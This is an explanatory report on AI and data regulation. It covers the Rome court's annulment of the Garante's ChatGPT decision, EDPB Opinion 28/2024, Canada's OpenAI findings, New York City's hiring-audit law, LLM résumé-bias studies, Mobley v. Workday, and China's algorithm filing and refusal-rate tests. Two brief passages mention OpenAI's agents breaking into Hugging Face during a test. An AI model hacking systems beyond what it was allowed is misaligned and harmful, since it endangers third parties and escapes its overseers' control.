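OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023. The Irish regulator formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante brought its formal charges and almost nine months before the Garante decided the case. The Garante referred the violations it considered ongoing, including the inaccuracy of ChatGPT's statements about people, to the Irish regulator and kept those it considered finished.

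The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's ordinary court, rejected that division on 18 March and annulled the whole decision. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator if the company sets up in the EU before a final decision. Regulators in other countries had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland. The judge also reasoned that deciding who may hear a case should not require a court to settle whether the violation was finished, which is a question about the merits. She did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, and each side bore its own costs because the questions were new.

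*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critical reply on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap for the period when ChatGPT launched. The court's rule prevents several regulators from punishing the same conduct, but it also lets a company under investigation change its regulator by opening an office. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm advises clients to treat the choice of country as "a strategic lever for risk management". The firm expects the Irish regulator to take up the unresolved allegations.

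Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that no other European regulator had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, although several had opened investigations in 2023. Regulators got more from negotiation and urgent orders. In June 2024, Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to put off training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. The Irish regulator took X to court that August, and X agreed to stop training its Grok chatbot on the disputed EU posts. The Garante has kept its ban on the Chinese service DeepSeek, and in July 2026 it fined the operator of the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, partly over its protection of minors, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported.

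### Is a trained model personal data?

Ireland's dispute with Meta led it to ask the European Data Protection Board how the GDPR applies to AI models, and the board answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024. Earlier that year, a regulator in Hamburg had argued that a language model does not store personal data, since it holds only parameters. On that view, the rights to access and erasure would cover the training data and the model's answers but not the model itself.

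The board took a middle position. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract people's data from it, either by attacking it directly or by asking it questions. The developer has to demonstrate this. The board accepted that legitimate interest can justify training if the developer passes the usual test. The aim must be legitimate, using the data must be necessary to achieve it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. That last judgment depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way, and on safeguards such as filtering the data and offering an easy way to object.

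The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. A company that adopts such a model should make appropriate checks on how the developer built it. If the model is anonymous, the earlier violation does not make its later use unlawful. If it is not, a regulator can order changes and, in a serious case, the deletion of the data set or the model itself, which would bring the FTC's remedy into European law. The board left nearly every conclusion to case-by-case assessment, so a developer cannot tell from the opinion alone whether its model complies.

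In May 2025, a German appeal court accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis for Meta's AI training. That November, the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The GDPR already covered AI training without mentioning it, but companies and governments evidently want more certainty than a general test provides.

### Four Canadian regulators, one set of facts

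In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the fullest findings on a foundation model, after jointly investigating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) reports that over 99% of the pretraining data came from the public web, including social media and forums where people discuss their health and politics. All four regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose but found the collection too broad. OpenAI argued that people had implicitly consented by posting publicly. The federal, British Columbian and Albertan regulators disagreed, because few people at the time could have expected a company to train a chatbot on their posts.

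The regulators disagreed on whether the complaint was resolved. The federal commissioner considered it conditionally resolved, since OpenAI now filters names and other identifiers out of its training data and had promised further changes. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* explains that British Columbia and Alberta declared it unresolved because their laws have stricter consent rules and OpenAI "cannot obtain" consent for scraped data. Quebec also left the question of consent open. A strict reading of the provincial laws would make every model trained on the open web unlawful, but neither British Columbia nor Alberta ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model.

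During the three-year investigation, OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in favour of newer models, and the federal commissioner counted their retirement towards resolving the complaint.

### Where the rights do not fit the technology

Clearview can find a person's face in its database and delete the entry, but OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it cannot do the same with a language model. Training on a sentence about someone slightly changes a huge number of parameters, which also encode everything else the model has learned. A developer would have to train the model again without the sentence to be certain of removing its influence. Researchers have developed methods that need less computation, known as unlearning, but further training has often restored the information they were meant to remove.

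Instead, OpenAI offers a blocklist that stops a person's details from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, and filtering of future training data. It does this only if it can verify that the information belongs to the person asking. Someone with a common name may learn only whether the name occurs in the training data. This is a workable substitute for erasure when the developer runs the model, although the person must hand over more personal data to use it.

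False statements are harder to deal with. A Clearview match can be wrong, but somebody can check it against the stored photograph and link. A language model composes each answer afresh and has no stored record about a person to correct. In 2025 noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his sons and included true details such as his home town. Blocking his name stops the false claim but also hides accurate information about him and anyone who shares the name. OpenAI can now have ChatGPT search the web before it answers a question about someone who has asked for a correction, and can block single details about public figures. Searching should reduce errors, but the web pages can be wrong and the model can summarise them incorrectly.

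None of these measures works once a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it. Italy's order against DeepSeek restricts the company's service, but people can still download its models and run them on their own computers. A regulator could order the developer to delete its copy and pursue businesses that use other copies, but nobody has a list of those copies, and the GDPR does not apply to individuals acting for purely personal purposes.

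### Harm without personal data

Data-protection law covers only personal data. A developer could remove every name from its training set, obtain consent for any other personal data and answer every request for access, and still release a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. The textbooks, research papers and computer code a model learns these skills from mostly contain nothing private. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, data-protection law would have been relevant to any personal information they exposed, but it did not limit the agents' hacking ability or require anyone to test it.

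The four Canadian regulators acknowledge in their findings that "easily foreseeable individual and social harms beyond privacy" lie outside their mandate. Their powers cover how OpenAI collected the data, what it told people and whether it checked its answers about them, but not whether it should have built a model that capable.

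## New York City's hiring-algorithm audit law

In 2021 New York City's council passed Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It is much narrower than data-protection law, covering only software that screens people for jobs and promotions. Buolamwini and Gebru had audited face recognition uninvited, but the new law required employers who use such software to commission an audit every year. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

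### A task force that could not define its subject

The city had earlier tried to examine its own software. A 2018 law required the mayor to convene a task force on "automated decision systems", which it defined as computerised algorithms that make decisions or help people make them. The task force of city officials, academics and campaigners began work that May and published its report 18 months later (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019).

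The members struggled with the definition from the first meetings. Read literally, it covered a clerk who totals a spreadsheet column and acts on the result. Some members wanted to keep it broad so that no harmful system would escape review, while others feared that the city would spend its effort on trivial tools. After discussing alternatives for months without agreement, the members proposed that agencies rank their tools by priority, based on factors such as how explainable a tool was and how much it could affect a person's liberty or finances. They did not settle how the ranking would work, and the report left out the enforcement powers that some members wanted for a new oversight office.

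One member from outside government denied that the broad definition was an obstacle. In remarks quoted in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, the member argued that an agency's purpose in using a tool should help decide whether it counts, so spreadsheets and other "multi-purpose technologies" could qualify. The argument also applies to a chat assistant. Outside groups also published a review, AI Now Institute's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), which complained that the city's processes were as opaque as its software.

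City agencies report their algorithmic tools every year under a later law. State auditors found that the city still relies on the agencies to say which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### Which tools the law covers

The New York City Council wrote a narrower definition for private employers in *Local Law 144 of 2021*. Under the law, an "automated employment decision tool" uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening candidates. The law excludes spreadsheets and calculators, among other things.

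The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had to decide what "substantially assist" meant. It went through two drafts and postponed the start twice. Its final version, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), covers a tool only if the employer does at least one of these things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
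- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and references, the law applies. A second employer that buys the same software but gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each is not covered, and applicants to the two firms cannot see the difference.

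A covered employer must have an independent auditor test the tool before first use and every year thereafter. The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped build the tool. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on its careers page is enough. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

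The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. At the top rate, a full year of violations would cost $547,500.

### An impact ratio without a pass mark

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

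The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply, and 60 men and 30 women advance. The rates are 60/200 = 30% for men and 30/150 = 20% for women, so the women's impact ratio is 20/30 = 0.67.

American employment lawyers usually compare this number with 0.8. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and courts do not treat a ratio above or below it as conclusive. In the example, the ratio would have reached 0.8 if six more women had advanced.

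Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance to employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the audit finds. The employer in the example could publish its 0.67 and keep using the software, though ordinary discrimination law would still apply. The department's sample audit, of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", gives white applicants a ratio of 0.58 and Asian applicants 0.65.

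That sample shows the variant of the formula for tools that give scores. It replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. Few employers interview half their applicants, so this variant can miss differences at the cut-off they actually use. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, the ratio at the real cut-off is 4% ÷ 16% = 0.25.

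Small groups cause the opposite problem. In another of the department's samples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which prevents such flukes but often removes Indigenous applicants from the results.

### Few audits, and no way to tell who owed one

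In autumn 2023, researchers sent 155 Cornell University students to look for the required documents. Each student searched employers' websites and job listings as an applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that of the 391 employers the students checked, 18 had posted audits, 13 had posted notices, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted audits.

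The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have judged that theirs fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check this, because the answer depends on how much weight a company's recruiters give a score. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance," meaning that the public cannot tell from a missing audit whether an employer broke the law. The sample consisted largely of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so warehouses and restaurants may behave differently.

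Employers that do use such tools have a reason not to publish their audit results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, and no federal agency has promised leniency to firms that publish one. A fine of $1,500 a day may look cheap next to a lawsuit. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail that test. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. The federal threat has weakened since September 2025, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints that rested only on unequal results, but applicants can still sue.

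Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), a team that included two staff members of the American Civil Liberties Union, assembled a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*. The city keeps no central file of audits, so they spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500 had published an audit. The law requires a new audit every year, but only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024.

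In this collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with nine in 386 because each audit reports many ratios and needs only one low ratio to count toward the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios. Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 applicants had not given their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 30/200 = 15% and their ratio 0.5. If all 50 were women whom it advanced, their rate would be 80/200 = 40%, higher than the men's. Under the worst case for each group, which is an extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown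 applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share would be 28%.

The department's rules allow made-up "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Some auditors gave imaginary applicants random scores, which provide no information about the software. Employers may also pool their records with those of other firms that use the same tool. Several companies that used the interview software HireVue published results that appeared to come from the same underlying analysis, so an applicant could not tell what results the tool had produced at a particular company. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), from a firm that sells software for these audits, lists the choice of metrics and the reliability of the data among the law's problems.

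### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

New York State's Comptroller audited how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective". When they made test complaints through the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. In one case, staff told the caller to complain to the employer.

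The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the quality of the data and how the employer had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department had taken its list of 32 from the Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union collections, so it had checked only companies that had published something. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

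The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to look into why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Yet few applicants could know enough to complain, since they see neither the score nor its weight. Wright and colleagues had thought the department lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

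The council has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, in New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

### A language model in the hiring chain

Lawmakers had in mind a product that a vendor trains to score applicants. A newer product might instead send each résumé to a general language model with the job description and a prompt to score the applicant from 1 to 10. The vendor writes the prompt, another company runs the model, and the employer sees a ranked list.

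| Organisation | What it holds | Duty under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and the model itself | None |
| Software vendor | Prompt, settings and scores from many employers | None |
| Employer | Applications, the weight given to each score, hiring decisions | Audit, publication and notice |
| Auditor | Whatever the others hand over | Must be independent for the audit to count |

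Under the department's guidance, the vendor is not responsible for the audit. A vendor may commission one and share it with customers, and many do, but the employer is liable if it is missing or defective. Wright and colleagues explain this choice by noting that a city can regulate employers within its borders more easily than software firms elsewhere, and that employment law is mostly about the relationship between employers and workers. The duty therefore falls on the organisation that knows least about how the software works. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

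The annual audit schedule is less useful too when a hiring tool uses a language model. The vendor can reword the prompt at any time, and the developer can replace the model. Either change could alter who gets an interview, but the audit remains valid until its year is up. The rules also let an employer rely on pooled records from other firms, whose job descriptions and instructions to the model may have been different.

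Some uses may escape the law. The rules cover scores, tags, rankings and recommendations, and exclude software that only transcribes or translates. A written summary of a résumé is not clearly any of these, though one that omits an applicant's best qualification may keep them from getting the job. The law does not cover software that searches for people to invite to apply, because they are not yet candidates. A recruiter might also paste 50 résumés into a chat assistant and ask for the best five. The law probably covers that ranking, but the employer may never learn of it and will have no records for an auditor.

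### Swapping the names on a résumé

An outsider can still test the model. Economists have long measured discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In 2024, Johann Gaebler, Sharad Goel, Aziz Huq and Prasanna Tambe applied this method to language models in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They took real applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district, altered names and other details that suggest an applicant's race and sex, and asked several models to assess the candidates. Any consistent difference must come from the altered details. They found moderate differences by race and sex, which mostly persisted when they changed the documents supplied or the wording of the task.

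Later studies disagree about who benefits. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested models that convert text into lists of numbers, ranking résumés by how closely their numbers matched those of the job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the tests and names associated with women in 11.1%. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five chat models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women got higher scores than equally qualified men, while Black men got lower ones. The effect on the chance of being hired was about one to three percentage points.

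Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks showed in 2025 that the prompt can change how biased a model's hiring decisions are. Earlier work had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate removed most of the bias. They added details a real employer would include, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Telling the model not to discriminate then stopped working, and interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models they tested favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. An employer cannot infer from a published study which group, if any, its own version of the software will favour.

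The name-swapping test and the impact ratio also measure different things. A model might ignore names but mark applicants down for gaps in employment, and so reject more women who had taken time off to raise children. It would pass the name-swapping test but could have a poor impact ratio. Name-swapping needs no records of real applicants, though, and an auditor can repeat it whenever the prompt or the model changes. The developer could run it before release, but only the vendor or employer can run it with the prompt they will use to screen applicants.

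### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit may make vendors responsible where the city's law did not. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose recruitment software many large companies use. Every employer rejected him, and in 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers in a California federal court. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions.

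In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed most of the case to continue. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the screening of applicants to it. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period.

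In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). These include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil-rights laws did not apply. The judge found this "odd" because the company's reasoning seemed to expose it to the laws of every state, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. At that point no court had decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

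If Mobley wins, vendors will have a strong reason to test their products for all their customers at once, which no single employer can do. The same reasoning may not extend to the company that trained the underlying model. Employers hand the screening to Workday, but a developer that sells general access to a model has not agreed to screen applicants. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also forbid customers to automate high-stakes employment decisions without human review, which would help it argue that its customers are responsible. In 2024, Colorado's legislature tried to give developers and employers separate duties by statute.

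### Why lenders test before they launch

American banks have faced a similar problem for longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending, and for decades regulators applied it to disparate impact, meaning practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage one group without a good enough business reason. Bank examiners visit regularly, without needing a complaint, and can ask to see a model, its data and the bank's own tests.

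In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two of the main bank regulators, told banks to have their models checked, before use and periodically afterwards, by people who had not built them. The guidance covered models bought from vendors, and told banks to ask vendors for evidence of how they had developed and tested their products. This put pressure on vendors without regulating them directly, because a vendor that refused could lose its customers.

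Large lenders therefore commonly test a credit model for group differences before launch. If they find one, they look for another version that predicts missed payments about as well with a smaller gap. Lenders generally may not ask credit-card or car-loan applicants their race, so lenders and regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. The method misclassifies many individuals, and lenders have disputed cases built on it, but it can reveal a pattern across thousands of loans. New York City's department forbids auditors to use such inferred data.

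Supervision also has weaknesses. Examiners' findings are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot measure how much discrimination supervision prevents. What examiners look for also depends on who is in government. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, after an executive order against the doctrine. A bank that built a credit model on a foundation model would also struggle to get the evidence the 2011 guidance asked for, since few developers disclose much about their training data.

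States can still bring their own cases. In the same month, Massachusetts's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, after alleging, among other things, that it had failed to test its lending models for disparate impact.

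## China's algorithm registry, from recommendation feeds to generative AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), began by setting up a registry of algorithms, whereas New York City's enforcement staff had no list of the employers that used hiring software. Since March 2022, companies have had to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. By August 2023, the government had extended this requirement to deepfake tools and then to chatbots.

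| | Recommendation algorithms | Deep synthesis | Generative AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Examples | Video feeds, search rankings, courier dispatch | Face swaps, cloned voices, generated text | Chatbots, image generators |
| Who must file | Services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" | The same, and firms that supply the technology | Services with the same properties |
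| What they file | Description, type of algorithm, training datasets, self-assessment | The same | The same, plus test questions, blocked keywords, data-labelling rules, user agreement and test accounts |
| What the public sees | Filing number and short description | The same | Names of the model and company, filing number |

### Recommendation algorithms

The Chinese government mostly promoted AI until early 2020, a period that Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the "Go-Go Era". Four agencies, coordinated by the CAC, then issued the first binding rules on algorithms, which DigiChina translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Under these rules, companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, may not use people's shopping habits to charge them unfair prices, and must protect the pay and rest of workers dispatched by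 algorithms. They must also promote "mainstream value orientations". The final text dropped a draft ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

The filing duty applies only to services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, and the rules do not define either phrase. Both phrases come from the CAC's 2018 rules on online platforms, which apply them to forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos and livestreams. The CAC evidently interprets them broadly, since some filings cover algorithms that dispatch food couriers.

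A company has ten working days after launch to file. The CAC then has 30 working days to issue a filing number, and it may refuse only if the paperwork is incomplete. The company must display the number on its website or app. A company that fails to file and then refuses to correct this can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000.

The filing website opened on the day the rules took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). That August the CAC published the first 30 entries, from companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most were a single page with six short answers. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, quote the entry for the trending list on Weibo, a social network. The entry reveals little that a reader couldn't have guessed.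 The algorithm adds up an item's popularity in searches, discussions and reposts, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

The CAC receives more information than the public sees. Sheehan and Du used screenshots in the registry's user manual to work out what companies must submit. Companies must name every training dataset and its source, state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. They do not appear to hand over the code. Canada publishes officials' answers to its own questionnaire, so its citizens can dispute a low score. Chinese users cannot do the same because the self-assessments are not public.

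### Deep synthesis

The second set of rules covers "deep synthesis", the use of algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The rules grew partly out of public alarm about face-swap apps (Sheehan 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*). Three agencies issued them on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Providers must visibly label material that could mislead the public and make sure that anyone whose face or voice a customer edits has agreed to it.

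The filing duty was almost the same as the earlier one, and the main change was a second kind of filer, the "technology supporter", which supplies the technology to other businesses. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once as a service provider for its own app and website and once as a technology supporter for the version it sells to companies. The registry therefore covers upstream developers, which New York's hiring law does not. The definition of deep synthesis is also wide enough to include chatbots, so most of them file under these rules too.

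### Generative AI services

The CAC's draft measures on generative AI, published in April 2023, would have required all generated content to be true and accurate, and given companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version, issued by seven agencies, softened both demands but kept the requirement that output reflect "core socialist values". It also requires companies to get training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and use personal information only with consent or on another legal ground.

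On filing, the measures refer companies back to the recommendation rules, but the CAC also set up a second, much stricter procedure. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes this procedure using policy documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. One lawyer explained, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

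The reason for the change is probably technical. A recommendation feed chooses among posts that people have already written, and China had long made platforms remove forbidden posts. A chatbot writes something new each time, so officials cannot judge it from a description of how it works and have to ask it questions.

By Bit Wise's account, a company goes through these steps:

1. It files the algorithm in the original registry, which is largely a formality.
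2. If the product is open to the public, it begins the second filing. The lawyers disagreed on whether the company or the CAC starts this.
3. It tests the model itself and submits a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. It gives the provincial office of the CAC accounts on the unreleased product. Officials, or possibly contractors, question the model.
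5. If they are dissatisfied, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
6. The CAC adds the model to a public list, and the company may launch.

Practice varied between provinces and from month to month, so the details may have changed. The CAC publishes no list of failures, and strictly speaking no company fails, because it can keep adjusting its model and trying again.

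Analysts disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, since officials test them before launch and can hold them back.

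### Question banks and refusal rates

The tests follow a technical standard. A technical document from early 2024 first set out how to do the security assessment that the generative AI measures require, according to SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards. A national standard replaced it on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but according to its introduction it supports the filing process. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard.

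The company writes three banks of questions, then draws random samples from them.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

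The model must therefore refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions have to cover China's political system, its ethnic groups, its history and its "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore cannot pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether, because the model has to discuss politics while staying within the limits.

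An answer fails the first test if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image or spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven violate other people's rights, for example through defamation. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply mainly to sensitive services such as medical information.

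The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14. In a 2,000-question bank, those minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to distribute the remaining 870. The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together, so a model could give unacceptable answers to all 20 questions about trade secrets, 1% of the bank, and still pass.

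A company must sample each source of training data before collecting from it and again afterwards, and may not use a source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After the data are filtered, people must check at least 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images, and find at least 96% acceptable. Companies may use foreign data, but only in "reasonable" proportion to domestic data.

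To keep up with changing models, the standard also requires companies to update their keyword list of at least 10,000 entries every week and their question banks every month, and to repeat their safety assessment after an important model update. New York's annual audit requirement has no similar provision for model changes. CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the Chinese standard, given how fast companies there release new models.

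### How many services have filed

Companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total was 190 in August 2024. These figures exclude the older algorithm filings, which the agency lists separately.

Another 955 apps and features had gone through a lighter process called registration, which local offices handle. It covers products that directly call a model that has already been filed, for example through a programming interface. The app must then show which model it uses and its filing number.

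Registrations are growing faster than filings. TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 988 filings and 598 registrations by the end of June, so in four months filings rose by 26% and registrations by 60%. Zhang's description of a simple registration fits the registered apps better than it fits the models.

The two tiers suit the way companies build products on foundation models, because officials question the model once and the businesses that build on it do not each have to repeat the process. But an app's own instructions can change how the model behaves, as happened with the hiring prompts that Karvonen and Marks tested, and a light registration may not reveal this.

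### What companies do not have to file

The generative AI measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, about 45% of which had completed the filing. Research institutions had built 60 of them and may never have planned to release them.

The exemption covers a bank's internal assistant and a laboratory's unreleased models. A Chinese developer could train a model far stronger than its public ones, use it for its own research and file nothing. It could also, without telling the CAC, run the kind of test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the exemption covers products sold only to businesses, though industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes ask companies to file those too.

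The filing requirement also applies to services, so people who download a model and run it privately have nothing to file. This matters more in China than elsewhere because its leading developers publish their models' weights. In July 2026, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said worldwide downloads of Chinese models had exceeded 10 billion (IT之家, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*, 2026).

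Most of the older systems in this history would not appear in the registry either, because tools such as an employer's private scoring system or a police face matcher are not online information services for the public. Since June 2025, separate rules on face recognition have required organisations that store the face data of 100,000 or more people to file with the CAC or its provincial offices.

### The postponed AI law

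In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would prepare a general AI law for the legislature. Two years later the law had made no progress in the cabinet's annual plan, according to Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025). A legal guide from Chambers describes a shift towards promoting AI's "healthy development" within existing law.

Narrower measures followed instead. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content both visibly or audibly and in the file's metadata. The rollout came days after the cabinet's "AI Plus" plan to spread the technology through the economy, summarised in IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law*. In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to mention AI, after explaining its aims, as reported in Cao (2025), *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges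 imposed by AI*. Officials also drafted rules for AI companions that imitate people, and one such service was among the autumn 2026 filings. By August 2026 the government had written nearly 200 key AI standards, according to the state news agency Xinhua in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

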